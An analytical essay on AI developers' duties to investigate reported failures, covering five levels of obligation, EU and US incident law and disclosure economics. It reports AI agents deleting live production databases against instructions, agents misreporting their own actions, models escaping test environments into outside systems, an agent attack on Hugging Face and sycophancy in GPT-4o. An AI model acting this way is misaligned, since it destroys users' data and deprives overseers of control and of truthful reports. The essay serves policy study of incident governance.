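# How Far AI Developers Should Be Obliged to Investigate Reported Failures

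## What a duty to investigate is and how it differs from a duty to report

A duty to investigate requires a party to look for facts it does not yet have about a failure, above all its cause. A duty to report is narrower, requiring the party only to tell an authority what it already knows. Makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft have worked under both duties for decades, but both are new to developers, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models and systems.

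A hypothetical case shows the difference. A twelve-person company runs an online appointment book for veterinary practices. On Monday afternoon, an engineer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer, to fix a failing test, then goes into a meeting. On Tuesday morning, the practices find their calendars empty because 41,000 appointments are missing from the live database. The company writes to the agent's developer, saying that the agent deleted the records after being told to leave the live system alone.

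Real complaints look much like this one. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from Replit had wiped a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a similar loss at a rental software company, followed by a 30-hour outage.

Such reports multiplied in 2026. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists 63 incidents in 2025 in which an agent's own action did the damage, and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. The count rests on web searches, so wider use of agents and more press attention may explain part of the rise. Incidents without any attacker rose from 13 to 77, and in those cases the explanation has to come from the companies that built and ran the agent. The most widely covered incident in the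 catalogue, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, brought the question to public attention. The first AI statutes with reporting duties date from about the same time.

### Five levels of obligation

The law could ask the developer in the veterinary case for very little or for a great deal.

Level 1 is the duty to report. The developer forwards the information it already has: the date, the product version and the customer's description of the loss. It does not have to examine its logs, so the authority learns little more than that a customer blames the agent.

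At Level 2, the developer also asks the company follow-up questions, such as what exactly the engineer typed, which passwords and access keys the agent could reach, and whether a colleague or a scheduled script was also working on the database that afternoon. Much of this information exists only on the customer's side. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives as examples the permissions a user granted, the account settings and the software libraries on the user's machine, and suggests that developers ask for them, as makers of ordinary software do. The people harmed may be even further removed from the developer. The vets complained to the booking company, which is the usual pattern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told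 the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency.

At level 3 the developer must establish the cause. It reads its own record of the session, runs the agent again in a copy of the situation, and removes one suspected factor at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. It may also have to ask its staff why nobody caught the problem before release. This work takes skilled people and can fail to find the cause.

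Level 4 is look-back and correction. If the agent emptied one database, it may have emptied others, so the developer searches stored sessions and old complaints for the same pattern, warns any affected customers, changes the product and checks that the change works. Wei and Heim, who compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries, treat the report as only the first step in such a sequence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that collecting information about incidents does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk.

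At level 5, outside access, the developer opens its records and, where necessary, the model to an investigator it does not control. Ezell and colleagues argue that a severe incident can justify access to the same model version in the same technical environment, either on the developer's premises or through a special interface. Outside access lets someone else check the developer's answers to the same questions about the deleted appointments, which matters because the developer has the most to lose from some of those answers.

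Investigation therefore begins at level 2, the first level at which the developer has to obtain information it lacks. Legal texts do not always separate investigating from reporting. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template first requires a likely cause and leaves the definitive root cause to a final report. A developer has to investigate to identify that root cause, even though the template is for reporting.

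### What there is to examine in a language model

The agent in the veterinary case runs on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece. The model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, so an investigator has no faulty line of code to find inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes training roughly as follows. A training program shows the model vast numbers of examples and, when the model makes a mistake, adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Later stages reward desirable answers and penalise undesirable ones.

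A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. Developers replace their models often, so if nobody kept the checkpoint used in the reported session, a test on the current model is a test of a different model.

The model is surrounded by ordinary text and software, including the system prompt and tools. The system prompt is an instruction that the developer places before every conversation, so a small edit to it can change the model's behaviour in all of them at once. Ezell and colleagues recall that in May 2025, after such an edit, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Tools are programs the model can operate, such as a browser, a command line or a database connection. The model in the veterinary case could run a bad command because it had tools, whereas without them it could at worst have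 suggested one.

The transcript records a single run's inputs, outputs, tool use and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A line in Monday's transcript that described the live database as a disposable test copy would be an excellent lead but not proof, because, as Ezell and colleagues caution, the written steps do not always match the process that produced the action. An agent's account after the event deserves even less trust. Wang and colleagues judged harm from the final state of files and databases because agents in several incidents had misreported what they did.

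Running the agent again is also hard to interpret, since the same input can give different outputs. A model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software then picks one at random, favouring the more likely fragments. Engineers can set the software to always pick the most likely fragment, but the outputs can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times this way and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 fragments, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 gave it as New York City.

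Rounding caused the differences. Computers round as they add, the order of the additions affects the rounding, and the order depends on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. With rewritten arithmetic routines, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do a batch of work that the standard software did in 26. Most services do not use them. If the developer reruns Monday's task once and the agent leaves the database alone, the developer has learned almost nothing. It needs to run the task many times and count how often the failure recurs.

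### Attribution, mechanism and organisational cause

When the booking company asks why its records vanished, it is asking several things at once, and they call for different evidence.

Attribution is the question of whether the AI system caused the harm. Comparing the transcript with the database's own log, which shows when the deletion happened and which account made it, might settle this. Public reports sometimes get attribution wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open, corrected 76 of them and found 2 that the sources contradicted. One was a headline claiming that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

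Mechanism is what in the model, its training or its setting produced the behaviour. Published reports seldom identify it. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion can come from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task. Each cause has its own remedy. Even full access to the model does not guarantee that a developer will find the mechanism. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, attribution was never in doubt. But according to Ezell and colleagues, the company could only hypothesise that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the flattery.

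The organisational cause of a failure is the reason the developer's own procedures did not stop it. The evidence for it comes more from how the company works than from its models. Sidhu and colleagues list design changes after release, documented safeguards, registers of the risks a company assumed, and the procedures staff use to approve decisions or escalate concerns. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, observes that aviation investigators almost always trace the decisions about maintenance, training and communication that preceded a technical failure.

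In the veterinary case, the developer could answer any one of these questions without answering the others. For example, if the database log tied the delete command to the agent's session, the developer would have settled attribution but would not yet know why the agent issued the command.

Suppose instead that the log is gone, and that a colleague ran a clean-up script the same afternoon. The developer rebuilds the situation and finds that the agent wipes the database in about half of the runs. That rate is realistic. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit deletion, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions, and in none of 15 control sessions in which the tests used a temporary database. The developer now has a good account of how the agent could have emptied the calendars, but still cannot tell whether the agent or the script did it.

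Or suppose old emails show that a tester warned of exactly these deletions six weeks before release, and no one followed up. That would explain much of how the organisation failed, even if no one ever finds out what in the training led the model to delete things. If a law requires a developer to find "the cause" without specifying which kind of cause it means, the developer can choose the one it is most comfortable answering.

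### Incidents, near misses and the trouble with a single root cause

Texts define "incident" differently. The definition that Ezell and colleagues take from the OECD requires actual harm, and an event that could plausibly lead to harm is only a "hazard". Wei and Heim also count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The wider definition is more useful to an investigator, and it should include cases where an agent acts against its operators' instructions.

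If Monday's agent had sent the same delete command through a read-only account, the database would have rejected it and no vet would have lost an appointment, but the mechanism inside the agent would have been the same. Near misses are also far more common than harmful incidents, at least in medicine. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions.

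A root cause is the underlying factor whose removal would have prevented the event. A contributing factor made the event more likely or worse but wasn't sufficient to cause it. Many investigators distrust the term "root cause", and the PocketOS deletion illustrates why. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Jer Crane, whose company lost the data, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. The hosting company's interface let a single call erase a storage volume without confirmation, the backups were on that same volume, and the agent could use an access token with very broad rights. A different choice on any of these points would have prevented or reduced the loss, so which one gets called "the" root cause depends more on who is choosing than on the event itself.

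In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) argue that the term "root cause analysis" pushes teams towards a simple linear story, and that teams may stop at whichever cause suits everyone involved. They describe a hospital patient who received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The analysis attributed the error to the presence of two lenses in the room and a failed double check. The hospital responded with a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster. A year later another patient in the same hospital received the wrong lens, this time selected by the surgeon. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US health agency, reports that some in the field prefer the term "systems analysis".

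Engineers who work on AI agents have begun to build this into their procedures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 failures in one agent system, describes a rule that every inquiry must name a trigger that set the failure off, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that kept it hidden. In the veterinary case, if the agent did it, these might be the failing test, an access key that opened the live database, and the lack of any alarm between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning. Ezell and colleagues instead sort causes by where they arise. System factors lie in training, the system prompt or the software around the model. Contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are observable slips, such as mistaking a live database for a test copy, and the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. Sorting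 causes this way helps a regulator identify who can make each repair.

A long list of contributing factors can let each party involved treat the harm as someone else's to fix. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands. They note that hospital inquiries tend to put the responsibility back on the hospital, even when a drug or equipment supplier it has no power over played a part. They also insist that an inquiry into systems must still address accountability when it finds real neglect. The PocketOS agent ran on Anthropic's model inside a coding tool from another company, Cursor, and used a token from the customer's side to erase data held by a third company, Railway. A duty to investigate that binds only the model's developer would cover Anthropic but not Cursor, Railway or the customer.

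## What AI law requires after a failure is reported

In December 2026, probably no AI law would oblige the agent's developer to investigate the company's loss of 41,000 veterinary appointments. The European Union's AI Act imposes such duties only for serious incidents, and only where the system does high-risk work or involves one of the most powerful general models. The American state laws apply only to injuries, deaths or catastrophic risk. The lost appointments do not meet any of these thresholds.

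The EU rules require the developer to investigate if an incident is serious enough, but they don't specify how thorough the investigation must be. The American laws and bills require only a report, which is level 1 of the five levels, although one bill would let a federal official order an outside assessment afterwards.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk when it does work such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit or performing a safety function in a lift. Article 73 (reproduced in full in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*) requires the developer of such a system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where it occurred.

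An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Near misses do not count as serious incidents.

The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. It has 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or breaks the law in a way that harms the public across several member states. These are outer limits, because the report is due as soon as the developer establishes that its system caused the incident or reasonably likely did. After a death, the report is due as soon as the developer suspects this. The developer therefore has to start investigating whether its system was the cause before it reports, but it does not have to finish.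 It may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, but Article 73 sets no deadline for the second.

This two-step arrangement deals with a problem that has already arisen elsewhere. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its own investigation.

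Paragraph 6 requires the developer, after reporting, to carry out "the necessary investigations" without delay, including a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. The developer must also cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later examination of the causes.

That puts Article 73 at level 3 and partly at level 4, but the wording is vague. Paragraph 6 mentions causes only in the ban on altering the system, and it doesn't define a "necessary" investigation. A developer could confirm that its system did the harm, estimate the chance of a repeat, add a filter and stop there, without learning why the system failed. A stricter reading is probably better, because nobody can choose a sensible correction without some idea of the mechanism. Even on that reading, the paragraph does not clearly require the developer to investigate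 the organisational cause, and it does not expressly require a look-back review for similar cases.

The duty to investigate also depends on the report, because paragraph 6 begins to apply "following the reporting of a serious incident". The developer is the first to judge whether an incident is serious, and if it decides the incident is not, paragraph 6 does not require it to investigate.

### The Commission's draft guidance

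The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the reporting duty. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025, with comments open until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). No final version appears to have followed. The draft is unfinished, and several of its lists end in placeholders.

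Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a malfunction is a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. The cause can be indirect, with a person's decision coming between the malfunction and the harm. For example, if a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the harm. The same applies to a recruitment tool that discards qualified applicants because of their gender, so that the employer never considers them. A developer therefore cannot avoid its duties under Article 73 merely by pointing out that a human made the last decision.

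The draft does exclude harm that comes from wrong and unexpected use, or from users' unexpected errors. This exclusion could matter in a case like the PocketOS deletion. If the agent had been a high-risk system and the harm serious enough, its delete command would have counted as a cause alongside the weaknesses in the surrounding systems. The developer could have replied that the customer made an unexpected error by leaving such a powerful access token within reach. To find out whether customers often do this, the developer would need to look through its records.

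The draft also says that a deployer, the organisation using the system, should tell the developer about a serious incident within 24 hours. If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, the developer's obligations pass to the deployer. If those obligations include paragraph 6, a deployer such as a bank or an employer would have to investigate a model whose internals it cannot inspect.

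Large areas fall wholly or partly outside Article 73. For AI in medical devices, and in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, the AI Act requires developers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The article does not apply to AI built into cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates those products separately.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, as in the original Act, but the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts. Since Article 73 binds only developers of high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

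### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Most of the agents in the incidents of 2026 run on general-purpose models. The AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful of these, which it calls models with systemic risk. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires their developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This sentence does not require them to investigate, so on its own it is at level 1.

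Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers investigating and reporting serious incidents. The first report is due within 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report no later than 60 days after that.

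The Code is also the clearest of these texts about causes. Signatories commit to investigating the causes and effects of a serious incident, and their reports must cover the chain of events and include a root cause analysis. The analysis describes the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure or bypassing of safeguards. If a signatory does not yet have some of this information, it must record what is missing.

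This is a level 3 duty covering attribution and at least part of the mechanism. The word "factors" is broad enough to include training, but the Code's examples are inputs and safeguards, and an analysis could cover only those. The Code's incident provisions do not specifically require the developer to explain why its own staff or procedures missed the problem. The 60-day limit runs from the incident's resolution, so a developer can delay the final report by keeping the incident open, though it must keep sending updates.

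*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Developers that have not signed are still bound by Article 55 of the AI Act and must show compliance in some other way.

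It is less clear which incidents count. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, not for models, and the definition centres on the four kinds of harm listed above. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covers the attack on Hugging Face, which did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. Commission guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but future incidents may not be.

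OpenAI reported that attack to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It filed no formal report on a May incident in which its models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported.

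### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and two sets of incidents from that summer were an early test of them. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. Each had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

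Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. A company that does not know whether a victim was in the EU has to find out. The regulator can therefore turn a level 1 duty into a level 2 duty by requesting information.

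By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Its spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Some accounts, including Fischer and Presta's, describe an investigation as already open, which goes further than the Commission did.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, since both sets of incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission, however, holds that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run from the start of a model's large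 pre-training run until its retirement. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption expressly mentions testing, which supports the companies' reading. Its exception for testing in real-world conditions could help the Commission, but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory and fits an escape poorly. The Commission has the stronger argument from the Act's purpose, because a model can damage other people's computers before anyone sells it. If the companies' reading prevails, a developer whose unreleased model breaks into another firm's systems during a test may have no duty under the Act to report or explain the event.

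If the Commission's reading prevails, the AI Office does not have to rely on the developer's own account. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office can obtain access to models and run independent evaluations, which amounts to level 5. It can also have a model restricted or recalled. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a company can weaken this remedy by saying that it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Unless the cause of the failure has been established, a regulator has little basis for judging either claim.

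### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

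A developer could meet the reporting requirement in one paragraph. The section that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require an actual or likely cause, or a follow-up report.

Few events qualify. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The last qualifying event is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly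 qualified.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. As amended, it uses essentially the same definition as California and also doesn't require the report to give a cause. Illinois' SB 315 has the same deadline and starting date. A shorter deadline warns the authorities earlier, but three days is very little time for the repeated runs needed to test a model's behaviour. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a fuller report later.

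California law can indirectly require an investigation. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for failing to follow it. If a company's framework commits it to root cause analysis, it must carry one out, but a promise only to "respond appropriately" obliges it to do much less.

### Bills in Congress

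The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version of these rules. It uses much of California's structure but drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under this definition, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report would give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Again, the developer would have no duty to find the cause, but the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce, could add to the required contents by regulation, including the cause, without another act of Congress.

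The bill goes further for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their safety measures and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. This would bring in outsiders at level 5 without any level 3 duty on the developer. The assessors would mainly judge whether the safeguards are adequate, though they would also have the access needed to try to find out why a particular agent acted as it did.

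The bill H.R. 9925 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the civil penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million per violation per day. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, who is the bill's lead sponsor, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Its passage could therefore displace the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois.

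A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers to report a much wider range of events. They would have seven days to report that a model had tried to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. The same deadline would apply to dangerous new capabilities and to near misses in which only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. Behaviour that appears only in a test designed to provoke it would be exempt, provided that the model is not in use and the behaviour does not suggest similar conduct in use.

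This bill comes closest to requiring an explanation. Reports would include any known or suspected safeguard failure and "other relevant causal or contextual information", and the developer would supplement them as it learned more. But it would have to provide this information only "to the extent known at the time of submission". The duty therefore stays at level 1, because a developer would have to share what it had found but could truthfully leave the cause blank if it had not investigated.

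Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026) records that the AI Incident Reporting Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went there on 23 July. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

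### The crash order for automated vehicles

The United States has required reports of one kind of AI failure since June 2021. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. Since a 2025 revision, they must report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, within five days, and lesser ones monthly.

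Unlike the triggers in the AI statutes, this one requires a company to establish only whether its software was on, not whether it caused the crash. This is easy to check, and it brings in crashes whose cause nobody yet knows. The report describes the vehicle, place, conditions, injuries and what happened, but it doesn't have to explain the software's behaviour. NHTSA decides which crashes to investigate further.

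Even a report of bare facts can mislead by leaving some out. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, so the regulator needed the video to learn of it. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### The regimes compared

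The table places each regime on the five levels. The levels describe what the developer must do without a specific request from a regulator.

| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Required content | Duty to find the cause | Maximum penalty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | No list in the article; the first report may be incomplete | Investigation required, but no express duty to establish the cause | National rules; the Act caps most fines on developers at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 3, partly 4 |
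| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Without undue delay | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | None stated | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 1 |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | As Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; final report 60 days after resolution | Chain of events, harm, response and root cause analysis | Yes | No separate fine; Article 55 applies | 3 |
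| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, reasons, short description, internal use | No | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially as California | 72 hours | Essentially as California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, in some cases without injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, reasons, internal use; regulations may add more | No | $1 million per violation per day | 1; outside assessment possible |
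| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Evasion of control, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days | Description, with causes as far as known | No | $2 million per violation per day | 1 |
| NHTSA crash order | Certain crashes with automated driving engaged | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | Facts of the crash and a narrative | No | About $28,000 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series | 1 |

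Coverage is uneven. Suppose the coding agent in the veterinary case had instead erased a hospital's patient records beyond recovery. The Commission's draft guidance lists the permanent loss of patient data among the signs of an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 would still probably not apply, because a general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. If the agent ran on a systemic-risk model whose developer had signed the Code, that developer would have to report the incident within two days and then produce a root cause analysis. In California, the same developer would have no obligation unless the erasure led to injury or death and counted as a loss of control or another critical safety incident.

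## Why a duty to report can discourage developers from looking

Under the American AI laws and bills, a developer has to report only what it already knows about a failure. A developer that knows little has little to report, and may prefer not to find out more. Economists and lawyers described this problem long before there were AI incidents, in work on cars, chemicals and household goods. They argue that when a company has to disclose whatever it learns about a danger, learning about the danger becomes more expensive.

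### The economics of disclosure

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) analyses firms that do not know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news, so customers cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding something or never looked. Under mandatory disclosure, the firm has to publish both.

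Some invented figures that fit the paper's formula for a simple demand curve show the effect. Suppose safe and dangerous products are equally common, and a firm earns $16 million if customers know its product is safe, $4 million if they know it is dangerous and $9 million if they assume an average risk. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that looks earns $10 million on average and a firm that does not look earns $9 million. Looking is therefore worth $1 million, even though half the news is bad, because the firm can adjust its price to the news.

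If firms can instead stay silent, and half of them look, customers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad news, so a silent firm earns only about $7.1 million. A firm that looks earns either $16 million or $7.1 million, about $11.6 million on average, so looking is worth about $4.4 million. A $2 million safety test would therefore pay for itself under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure.

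Firms always gain more from looking when they may keep quiet about what they find, an observation Polinsky and Shavell credit to Farrell (1986) and Shavell (1994). But customers lose when firms hide bad news, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple test for which one is. They also point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should require disclosure, because the requirement could then no longer discourage firms from looking. This is the economic case for pairing a duty to report with a duty to investigate.

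### A worked example

Most AI incident reports go to an authority and not to customers, and a simpler model fits that situation. A developer will look for a defect unprompted only if

q(B − F) > c

where q is the chance of finding a defect, B is the private gain from fixing it, F is the cost of having to disclose it and c is the cost of looking.

Suppose a developer wonders whether its coding agent tends to delete live databases. Searching for such a defect would cost $0.3 million, and the developer puts the chance of finding one at 20%. Fixing the defect would be worth $5 million in customers kept and support costs avoided, but disclosing it would cost $12 million in legal fees, lost contracts and staff time spent answering the authority. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

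The left side of the formula is 0.2 × (5 − 12), or −$1.4 million. Subtracting the cost of the search gives the developer an expected loss of $1.7 million. Without a duty to disclose, the same search would have an expected gain of $0.7 million.

One remedy is to make disclosure cheaper. In this example, the developer would look if disclosure cost less than $3.5 million. The other remedy is to penalise developers that do not look. If the authority detects one in ten failures to look, the penalty must be more than $17 million, so that a tenth of it exceeds the $1.7 million loss.

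The caps in California and New York, at most $3 million per violation, are far below that, and they apply to failures to report, not failures to look. The EU's cap, which rises with turnover, could exceed that amount for a large developer. In American car safety, the cap for a related series of violations was $15 million in the early 2000s and $35 million in 2014, and is now about $139 million. But authorities often settle for much less. CNN/Money (2005) described a case in which General Motors (GM) was slow to report failing windscreen wiper motors, and the car safety regulator, NHTSA, offered to settle for $3 million. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the expected fine would be only $0.3 million.

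### When liability or reputation changes the result

The worked example leaves out the compensation a developer might owe to people harmed by an unfixed defect. If the developer expects to pay compensation, avoiding it is part of the gain from looking. With the same numbers, looking is financially worthwhile once the expected compensation for an undiscovered defect exceeds $8.5 million.

The effect of a duty to report depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's main model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under this rule, because customers who expect full compensation do not care how dangerous the product is. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. If customers can take precautions, the firm even has a reason to publish the risks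 it finds, since careful customers cost it less in compensation. An AI developer, for example, would want to warn customers not to give its agent access to a live database. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In the model, firms take just enough care to avoid liability, so a duty to report again discourages them from looking for risks.

All of this assumes that victims can prove what harmed them. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has questioned that assumption in work on toxic products since *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) argues that corporations can hold off lawsuits by controlling what scientists know about their products, because victims need the same information to show causation. On this argument, a company faces less risk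 in court if it leaves a chemical untested. Wagner (2004) also criticises existing laws for not requiring companies to assess the harm they may cause, and for subjecting companies that do assess it to more regulation.

Victims of AI failures may have the same difficulty. In the veterinary case, the booking company could show that its records had vanished, but the best evidence of what the agent did is a transcript on the developer's servers. If the developer never opens the transcript and later deletes it, the company may be unable to prove its claim. Liability would not encourage this developer to investigate unless a court could order it to produce the transcript or could hold the missing transcript against it.

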